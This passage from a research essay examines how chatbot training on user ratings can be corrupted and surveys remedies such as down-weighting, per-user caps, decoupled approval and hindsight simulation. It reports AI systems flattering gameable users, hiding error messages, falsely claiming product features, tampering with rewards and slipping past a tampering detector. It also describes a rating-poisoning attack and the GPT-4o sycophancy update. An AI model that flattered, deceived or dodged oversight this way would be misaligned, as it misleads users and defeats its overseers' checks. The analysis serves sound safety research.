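Detection also intrudes on privacy, since software has to search personal conversations for signs of illness. A developer that only drops ratings can delete each flag along with its rating, but restricting a user requires attaching the flag to an account, which creates a record that a particular person seemed manic. Nie and colleagues removed unsafe content and identifying details from Meta's conversations before annotation and training, and a developer could filter out compromised ratings at the same stage. But protecting privacy can also make detection harder. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations for privacy reasons, and dependence may be visible only across many.

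Dropping a rating may not be enough if the developer still uses the conversation as a training prompt. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so it could not reward emoji use. The chatbot's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this rise to models copying the style of earlier messages. Flattery might spread the same way, although they did not test this. If so, a developer that discards a manic user's thumbs-up should also avoid training on the admiring messages that led to it.

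### Lowering a rating's weight

The effect of counting doubtful ratings at a tenth of their value depends on how well the model can recognise the users who gave them. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable, suppose the developer multiplies the gameable users' ratings by w. Being honest with everyone then scores 686 + 6w, and flattering only the 20 scores 686 + 20w, which is higher for any w above zero. A policy that can tell the groups apart chooses the highest-rated reply for each group, and multiplying all of a group's ratings by the same positive number does not change which reply that is.

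A lower weight does help when the model is unsure whether a user is gameable. Flattery scores higher only when the probability that the user is gameable exceeds a threshold, and a weight of 0.1 raises that threshold from 42% to 88%. The model therefore needs stronger evidence before it targets anyone, and it flatters fewer users by mistake.

Weights also matter when training includes the penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting one. With the weight included, the ideal trained policy gives reply y to message x with a probability proportional to

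reference probability of y × exp(w × R(x,y) / β),

where R(x,y) is the rating. Suppose the reference model is honest with a gameable user nine times out of ten and validates the user once. The user rates validation 0.7 higher than honesty, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of validation by e^(3.5w).

| Weight on the user's rating | Probability of validation after training |
|---|---|
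| 1 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0 | 10% |

The weight works here because it shrinks the rating but not the penalty. If the developer instead gives the whole conversation a tenth of its usual weight, both shrink by the same factor, w cancels out, and the probability goes back to 79%.

The protection also wears off if the reference model changes. If each new release becomes the reference for the next round of training, a weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of validation by about 1.4 each round. After ten rounds the probability reaches 79%, the same as after one round at full weight. Nie and colleagues at Meta used a reference that shifted during training, a moving average of the initial model and later versions. A developer that relies on low weights needs to measure drift from a fixed model as well as from the last release.

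Applying the weights while fitting a reward model may have little effect. If the reward model can distinguish gameable users from others, it will still predict that they like validation, because few other ratings in similar conversations contradict theirs. The developer would do better to shrink the predicted reward later, when training the policy.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a related problem in networks that classify examples. Weighting the examples affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded as long as the networks could separate the training examples. This makes sense because a weight changes the penalty for a mistake, and a network that fits its training data makes few mistakes. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible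 with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reviews other findings that importance weights need regularisation or early stopping to work, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses the early phase of training, when the weights do work. Developers should therefore check that weighting the examples changed the finished model.

Weights have another use, which is to correct for who chooses to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows why this is difficult. Let q be the share of replies that are good, r the probability that a user rates a good reply, and κ how many times likelier a user is to rate a bad one. Then

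share of replies with a thumbs-up = q × r

thumbs-downs per thumbs-up = κ × (1 − q) / q.

Suppose 5% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If people rate good and bad replies equally often, a third of the replies are good. If they are four times as likely to rate a bad one, two thirds are good. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence about κ. The equations correct for people who stay silent, but they assume that everyone who rates a reply judges it correctly, so they don't correct for ratings from people the chatbot has misled.

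### Capping each user's weight

A cap on each user's ratings stops people who rate far more often than others from dominating the data. It is most useful against ratings from dependent users and from people who talk all night during a manic episode. It does little when users lack information, because a thousand travellers can each give one thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation. It also would not stop the targeting in the example above, where every user gave only one rating. Capping loses some detail about frequent users, whose many ratings may be sound.

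To apply a cap, the developer has to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic would have to apply the cap before it separates ratings from users' identities, or attach a random code to each person's ratings.

Protecting users' privacy can also cap each user's influence on the model. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method based on differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can depend on any one person's data. The privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributes, not only a single rating. The method was relatively inefficient on complex tasks, and its theoretical guarantee of accuracy needs strong assumptions.

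Taking a median also limits how much one person can influence the result. If five people score a validating reply 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the average is 0.38 but the median is 0.2, and the last person cannot raise it by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a separate reward model for each person, takes the median of each parameter, and proves a limit on what anyone can gain by misreporting. But it also proves that a method that prevents any gain from misreporting may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. A median can also ignore a minority with unusual but legitimate needs. If the developer takes a separate median for each type of user, the median gameable user still prefers validation.

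Caps matter most against sabotage. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who, like any ordinary user, could prompt a chatbot and rate its replies but not write them. The attacker prompted a 7-billion-parameter model so that it sometimes made a false claim, and approved the replies that contained it. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings in the training data came from this attack, the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the problem.

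In a similar experiment with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings rather than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary ratings concern something else and don't counteract them.

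A cap on each user's ratings should therefore be a fixed number, not a percentage. A 3% cap, like Meta's limit on each chatbot character, would let one person supply 300 of 10,000 ratings, three times as many as the attack needed. Even a strict cap would not stop an attacker with many accounts.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming answers, but it did not repeat the false facts at ordinary volumes of malicious ratings. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated them in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, flattery is a worrying case, because chatbots can already flatter.

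Vulnerable users' ratings are less uniform than attackers' ratings, but many vulnerable users may reward the same kind of reply, and sound ratings on other subjects may not cancel theirs out. A cap on each user's influence can't prevent this, because the effect comes from many users together.

### Replacing ratings with another judge's score

A judge other than the user can help with all three kinds of compromised rating. It can read the error log that the user never saw, and its judgment isn't impaired by mania or attachment to the chatbot. But the developer loses the user's knowledge of what they needed. In tests with planted errors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a strong AI judge picked out the only corrected reply just 54.6% of the time when the larger of two models had needed a comment to make the correction.

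Judges can also overrate harmful replies, just as users can. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to discourage distortion, and the AI vetoes that Williams and colleagues used missed subtle steering.

The chatbot should not judge its own responses. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small models as shopping assistants in a simulated online shop and trained them every night on the attempts that a judge accepted. On a test scored from 0 to 100, models that judged their own work averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two, while models trained on true outcomes averaged 63 after two weeks. In a longer experiment, the models were also given the customer's reaction before judging themselves, and they ended the year at 5, below their starting score. These models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger one might judge itself better.

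A developer can limit the loss by replacing only the flagged ratings. In the classifier example, the judge would score the 15,850 flagged conversations, and the users' ratings would stand in the other 284,150. A wrongly flagged conversation would have the judge's rating instead of the user's, which is usually better than having no rating.

### Keeping only complaints

If the developer ignores praise, approval from a manic, dependent or deceived user can no longer train the model to repeat a harmful reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints and corrections, and had a model select those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. This filter kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

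But complaints can be compromised too. The man with the billion-pound brain might have disliked being told to sleep. The 20 gameable users in the earlier example rate honesty 0.3, so their complaints would still push the model away from honesty with them, and they would never complain about flattery. The developer therefore has to check complaints as well, as Peng and colleagues did with objections to proper refusals. It is safer to revise the reply in response to a complaint and then have someone other than the user decide whether the revision is better.

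The developer also loses the evidence that praise provides about what the model should keep doing. One alternative is to keep praise only when the user clearly approves of the result. Kongsilp's simulated customers often thanked the assistant warmly and left after it had failed. A separate model read each customer's reaction and decided whether the attempt was worth learning from. An early version of this model mistook such thanks for approval. After learning from between one and three polite goodbyes, three of five shopping models collapsed on the first day and mostly stopped buying anything.

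A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict, and scored it only if it was. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it scored 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. It also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements of satisfaction instead of 70%. Kongsilp had designed the simulated customers and built the new version after seeing the earlier failures, so this was not an independent test.

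Four of the five models trained with the later version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more for the models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. Having so few lessons may be the cause, but some models in an earlier experiment learned from even fewer examples and held their gains for two weeks.

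Reading reactions carefully does not help when the user lacks information. In a second simulation, customers asked for changes to flights and orders but could not see whether the assistant had made them. The reading model interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on these conversations, the larger of the two assistants, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 2% of airline tasks, down from 25%. For such tasks, the developer has to check the database to see whether the changes were made.

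### Asking about a reply the user did not receive

All of these options begin with a rating of the reply that the chatbot sent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed changing what the person rates. Applied to a chatbot, their method would work as follows:

1. The chatbot drafts two replies independently, using the same policy for both.
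2. It sends one of them and continues the conversation.
3. The user rates the other.
4. Training uses that rating to change the probability of the unsent reply only.

Suppose a user thinks a frank reply deserves 6 points and a flattering one 4, but the good mood from receiving flattery adds 5 points to whatever they rate next. If they rate the reply they received, flattery gets 9 points and frankness 6. If they instead rate an unsent draft chosen independently of that reply, and the chatbot sends flattery half of the time, the good mood adds an average of 2.5 points to either kind of draft, so frankness gets 8.5 and flattery 6.5.

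In general, let k be the reply that the person rates, a the reply that the chatbot sends, δ(k) the person's undistorted approval of k, and c(a) the change in the rating caused by a. The recorded rating is δ(k) + c(a). The chatbot chooses a and k independently, so c(a) adds the same average amount to the rating of every k, and the ranking of replies by average rating depends only on δ. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the average training update is the same as it would be with undistorted ratings.

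The method was tested in REALab, a simulated world where an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks records its reward. The agent can tamper with the reward by moving the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
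| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval of one action at a time, which gave the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The approval came from another trained network with accurate knowledge of the task, not from a person.

The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. A classifier that filters out today's compromised ratings could similarly miss those produced by a model that has trained against it.

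Decoupled approval fails when reading a reply is enough to persuade the user. The user has to read the unsent draft to rate it. If the draft falsely says that a booking succeeded, the user will believe it and rate it highly, whatever the chatbot sent. In the example with points, if reading the flattering draft adds 5 points to that draft's rating, flattery gets 11.5 and frankness still gets 8.5. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that these violate their assumption.

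Lasting influence is also a problem for decoupling. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. Such a user would rate a draft that offered another game above one that suggested a walk, so the influence would not raise both ratings equally. Decoupling therefore works best when a passing mood makes someone rate every reply more generously. It can't supply missing facts or undo a delusion, and it requires the user to read and rate an extra reply.

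### When vulnerable users' ratings disappear

If the developer drops every rating from people in crisis, the chatbot is no longer rewarded for flattering them or for treating them well. A dismissive reply to a suicidal person then scores the same as a careful one. The formula with the penalty suggests that the chatbot would keep treating people in crisis as the reference model did, which is good enough only if the reference model treated them well.

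Even if a group's ratings are removed, the model's treatment of that group would probably change, because a model applies what it learns from one group to others. If most users reward brisk answers, the chatbot may become brisk with someone who has just lost a child, and that person's thumbs-down will no longer count. Kongsilp's second simulation shows that a gap in the data can do damage even when every training example is correct. Models trained only on true successes, about three quarters of them from airline tasks, got worse at telephone support, which their training did not include. The larger model's success rate on telephone support fell from 32% to 10%. The experiment had only three runs for each size of model.

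The training data therefore has to represent these users in some other way. Clinicians could compare replies to people in crisis, and people who have recovered from an episode could say what would have helped them. A small number of examples may be enough, since Peng and colleagues changed a reward model's treatment of refusals by correcting only 572 labels. But if fewer than 6% of flags are correct, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 flagged conversations to find 572 that showed severe vulnerability, and most of the people whose conversations they read would not be in crisis. Using volunteers' conversations or invented ones would avoid this intrusion, but these may differ from what people write when alone and frightened.

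## Asking again later: ratings informed by outcomes

A developer can ask the same person again once they know how things turned out, instead of discarding a doubtful rating or giving the decision to another judge. Some users, such as the traveller with the false booking confirmation, will have changed their minds by then. But later ratings are harder to collect and harder to match to a particular reply.

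### Instant ratings as forecasts

Someone who rates advice right after reading it is predicting how well it will turn out. A customer who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's television recommendation, for example, expects to like the television. The chatbot can get that thumbs-up by finding a good television or by raising the customer's expectations of a bad one.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related problem, in which raters see only part of what has already happened. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to the user and a failed one −1, and a user who sees no error is 80% sure the installation worked. After a failure, hiding the error gets an average rating of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while showing it gets −1.

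Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the best ratings is not the best policy, it must have at least one of two faults. It may make its results look better than they are, which they call deceptive inflation, or sacrifice real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. An assistant that fills the screen with unwanted logs to show it has been working has the second fault. In theory, both faults disappear if raters know exactly how the assistant behaves and reason perfectly, because a screen without errors would then no longer reassure them.

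In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training the model with RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but its answers and programs were hardly more often correct. In one of the story experiments, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it.

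The size of this effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original experiment's code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and did so without human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiments provide little evidence of how often ordinary training on annotators' ratings leads models to do so.

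### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice to collect better ratings would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which simulates the outcome and shows it to the rater before they give a rating.

Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation and s a possible state of the world, such as one in which the television has the feature the user needs. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user acts as a person in state z would. It is the average of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^N r_N, where each r is the benefit at one later step and γ, a number below 1, gives distant steps less weight. Then

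foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P_W(s) × EU(s, z).

b(s | z) is the probability that the user assigns to s after the conversation, and P_W(s) is the probability assigned by a separate simulator, or world model, without access to the conversation. The chatbot can influence what the user does next in both formulas, but it can influence how good the result is expected to be only in the first.

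Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer lacks it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot lies and the customer becomes 95% sure that the set has 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while an honest reply leads to no purchase and scores 0. Now suppose a simulator reveals the outcome but is wrong a fifth of the time. The lie then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the honest reply scores higher even with an unreliable simulator.

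This protection covers what the chatbot says about an action, but not every error the simulator makes about the action itself. If the simulator is too optimistic about new businesses, a chatbot that tells people to quit their jobs and start a business will still score well, even if it describes the plan honestly.

#### The shopping, restaurant and course experiments

Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise shoppers, people choosing a restaurant and students choosing an online course. Each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and simulated the outcome. It also supplied all the training ratings, in place of people, by choosing the more satisfactory of two conversations.

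A user who chose nothing got a utility of 0, and one who chose an option without the required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter shopping assistant, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) does not use one.

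| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, instant ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, instant ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on instant ratings went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell, until customers were almost perfectly satisfied but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, the assistant trained on instant ratings said that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the listing did not specify the resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest television listed as 8K. Still, shoppers' utility after hindsight training was 0.18, only slightly better than buying nothing. Satisfaction and utility also diverged under instant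 ratings when the assistant gave advice on restaurants and courses, and hindsight raised utility there too.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a public hallucination test where higher is better, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on instant ratings, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

#### The test with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned them to one of two shopping assistants, both trained on simulated ratings. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

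| | Trained on instant ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have shown the two assistants to be about equally good, but their second ratings differed by more than a point.

The session took about five minutes, and participants didn't spend their own money or live with the product. In this study, hindsight meant being told a fact, so the results support it as a remedy for missing information. The study did not test whether hindsight helps someone who is manic or attached to the chatbot.

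Shopping is also well suited to simulation, because a list of features is enough to judge whether the customer chose well. In a separate check, the simulated rater agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten shopping scenarios tested. There is no such list for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, and a simulator would have to guess both what they would do and how it would turn out.

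A simulation that stops too early can miss slow harm. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps can distort the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible benefits at one step. If benefits range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the error is at most about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. A week of simulated outcomes could therefore be long enough to judge a choice of restaurant but far too short to judge a decision to stop taking medication.

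### Asking real users again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks real users about the same chatbot conversation twice. It first asks for a rating when the user discusses a subject such as travel, shopping or homework with a chatbot. If the user later opens a related email, such as a hotel confirmation, the extension shows them the original conversation and asks whether they would change their rating. The browsing history from between the two requests stays on the user's computer unless they agree to share it on that occasion.

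Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. Ratings of trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Ratings of relevance changed more often, in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were upward. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another raised a rating after checking the chatbot's answer against several papers.

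The study had few participants, and homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, so these numbers can't show how often users in general would change their minds. The questions may also have caused some of the changes. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. That would be good for users, but people who receive follow-up surveys may then stop being typical of people who don't.

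It is simpler to ask about regret directly, with a question like "Did you act on this advice, and would you do so again?" But the developer has to be careful about where the question appears. A message asking whether a woman has left her husband could put her in danger if he sees it on a shared tablet. To match the answer to the original rating, the developer also has to keep the two linked for weeks, which somewhat reduces the user's privacy.

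### Breaks and social measures

A developer can also ask people for their view after some time away from the chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

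Such a break would be a natural time to ask for renewed consent. Doctors who enrol an unconscious patient in a study are expected to ask whether the patient wants to remain in it once the patient can decide. A developer could similarly set aside the ratings from a period of very heavy use and ask the user, after two weeks away, whether it may train on them. The deactivation study did not test this, and it probably excluded the people for whom asking again would matter most, because participants had to be willing to accept $40 a week to stop using AI.

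Health and social life can be measured without asking people to judge the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a three-week trial in which 1,400 adults were assigned to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. The trial measured how much time they spent with other people and how satisfying they found that time, as well as what they thought of the chatbot. A rating of the chatbot's replies would not cover the harm to relationships described in the title.

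Later measures can also favour a product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a well-being tool for university students, in which loneliness and sense of belonging improved slightly compared with the control group. A developer that looked only for delayed harm would miss such benefits.

### Missing answers and uncertain causes

Many people never answer a second survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and only 439 answered a follow-up about a year later. If the people who answer again differ from those who don't, the results can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice, and it works out well for 700 and badly for 300. Most of the 300 delete the app, so only 10% of them answer a later survey, compared with 40% of the 700. Then 280 of the 310 answers are favourable, and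 the advice appears to have worked for 90% of people instead of 70%.

*Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which adjusts the results for each person's estimated likelihood of returning. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about the missing people that the data can't fully test. Randomised trials have the same difficulty when one group drops out more than the other. In the deactivation study, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because participants were paid $80 for the longer break and less than $6 for the shorter one.

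Even a complete set of answers may not show which reply caused the outcome. If a user exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot in a month and ends it lonelier, the cause could be one message, the whole pattern or something unrelated. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, point out that training on the final outcome alone gives the same credit to a mistake and to its later repair. They also credited each part of a conversation according to the simulated user's next reaction, but gave more weight to whether the task succeeded. Average success on nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one.

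Their method counts a user's confirmation as progress and a challenge as friction, which is reasonable when the user wants to change a flight. But a deluded user would confirm flattering replies and challenge those that raise doubts, so the method would again rely on the user's impaired judgment, this time to decide which reply deserved the credit.

Delayed outcomes are more useful for comparing whole versions of a chatbot than for judging single replies. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people in each group. If a single reply changes someone's well-being a month later by 0.01 standard deviations, a test would need 160,000 people per group. If using a different version for a month changes it by 0.1, the test would need 1,600.

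### Predicting the long term from early signs

A developer that can't wait six months for every experiment can try to predict the result from earlier measurements. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term measurements into a "surrogate index". The developer uses past data to estimate the average long-term outcome for people with each pattern of early results, then compares the predicted averages for the two groups in a new experiment. In data from a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

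The method assumes that the new product affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements, and that those measurements still predict the outcome as they did before. Training a chatbot to improve the early measurements can make both assumptions false.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users say after three days that its advice helped. In past data, 80% of those who said yes were better off six months later, compared with 30% of those who said no, so 55% were better off overall. The developer trains on the three-day answer, and the share saying yes rises to 70%. The index now predicts that 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% will be better off. But the chatbot raised the share by persuading a fifth of users that bad advice had worked. Because they stop looking for help elsewhere, only 10% of them end up better off. The true figure is 0.5 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, which is four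 points lower than before the training, although the index predicted a rise of ten points.

A developer can reduce this risk by leaving some early measurements out of training, and by following a random sample of users for the full six months after each major release to see whether the old relationship still holds.

### Lessons from recommender systems

Companies that recommend videos and posts faced these problems before chatbot developers did. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explained that the company surveys viewers about videos they have watched and counts watch time as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars. Since few people answer, YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. This is better than counting hours, but the prediction is still a proxy, and a satisfied viewer may give five stars to a false medical video.

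In a 2023 experiment with about 800 Twitter users, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared ranking posts by engagement with ranking them by what users said they wanted. Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed people more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other political side than a chronological feed did. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side, so stated preferences may not be a neutral standard either.

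*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, studied about 2,000 smartphone users. Participants who were allowed to set limits on their future use cut their use of tempting apps by 16%. Participants paid temporarily to use these apps less kept using them less after the payments ended, as would be expected if use is habit-forming. Using a model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

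These findings suggest asking people before they are tempted as well as afterwards. Someone who tells a chatbot on Sunday that they want to stop chatting at midnight every night this week gives the developer a standard for judging a three-hour conversation on Thursday night. This works for people who know they have a problem, but it helps less with those who have never thought of their use as one.

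### When the second rating is no better

A later rating corrects an earlier one only if, by then, the person can see the harm and their standard of judgment has recovered from any impairment. The cases from earlier sections differ on both points.

| Case | Is the harm visible later? | Is the person's judgment sound later? | Does delay help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False booking confirmation | Yes, at check-in | Yes, it was never impaired | Yes |
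| Advice that left out a better treatment | Not unless they hear of it | Yes, it was never impaired | Usually not |
| Flattery during a manic episode | Yes, after recovery | Yes, if they are well when asked | Yes |
| A lasting delusion | They explain the evidence away | No | No |
| Dependence that the person now endorses | They don't see it as harm | It has changed and may never change back | No |

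Timing matters most for the manic user, because recovery can be unsteady and a survey sent on a fixed date could reach him during a relapse. People who keep their false beliefs may still approve of the interaction even after acting on those beliefs, as many Claude users did.

Hindsight replaces the user's beliefs about the outcome with better ones, but the formulas for foresight and hindsight both score that outcome by the same preferences. If the chatbot has changed those preferences, the change affects both ratings. A simulated rater could apply the preferences of someone the chatbot had not influenced, but the developer would then have to choose whose preferences to use.

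Delaying the rating can even reward deeper influence, as longer horizons did with Bob. A model trained on approval after a month gains from a false belief that lasts that long, but the belief's persistence would earn no extra reward if approval were measured after one minute. It is safer to use late ratings to veto replies that users come to regret than to reward replies that they still praise.

Retention is also a delayed signal, but dependent users come back whatever they think of the chatbot. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants at first found chatbots that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than chatbots that avoided one. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet participants grew sadder about conversations ending, and those with relationship-seeking chatbots became keener to seek AI companionship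 in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Repeated ratings would reveal the declining enjoyment, but return visits could easily increase as people wanted the chatbot more.

Measuring by retention can also misclassify a success as a failure, since a person who used a chatbot to get through a divorce may leave because they no longer need it. The users who stay longest may also be the ones who would benefit most from leaving. In the deactivation study, the people who had held ChatGPT accounts longest had the largest reductions in loneliness when they stopped using it.

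## Testing a model before release when user approval can mislead

A developer that waits for users' later ratings learns of a harm only after it has affected people. Tests before release can catch the harm earlier, but not if the developer scores them by the same user approval that skewed the training. OpenAI made this mistake with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

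OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

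Changes that pass testing separately can fail together, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 higher. One change raises the weight on the thumbs reward from 0.30 to 0.35. Another adds memory, which makes the flattery more personal and raises its advantage on the thumbs reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

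| Changes made | Flattery loses on the primary reward | Flattery gains on thumbs | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.210 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | Frank |
| More weight on thumbs | 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 | 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 | Frank |
| Memory | 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.210 | 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.180 | Frank |
| Both | 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 | 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.210 | Flattering |

OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts without real users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their impressions because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

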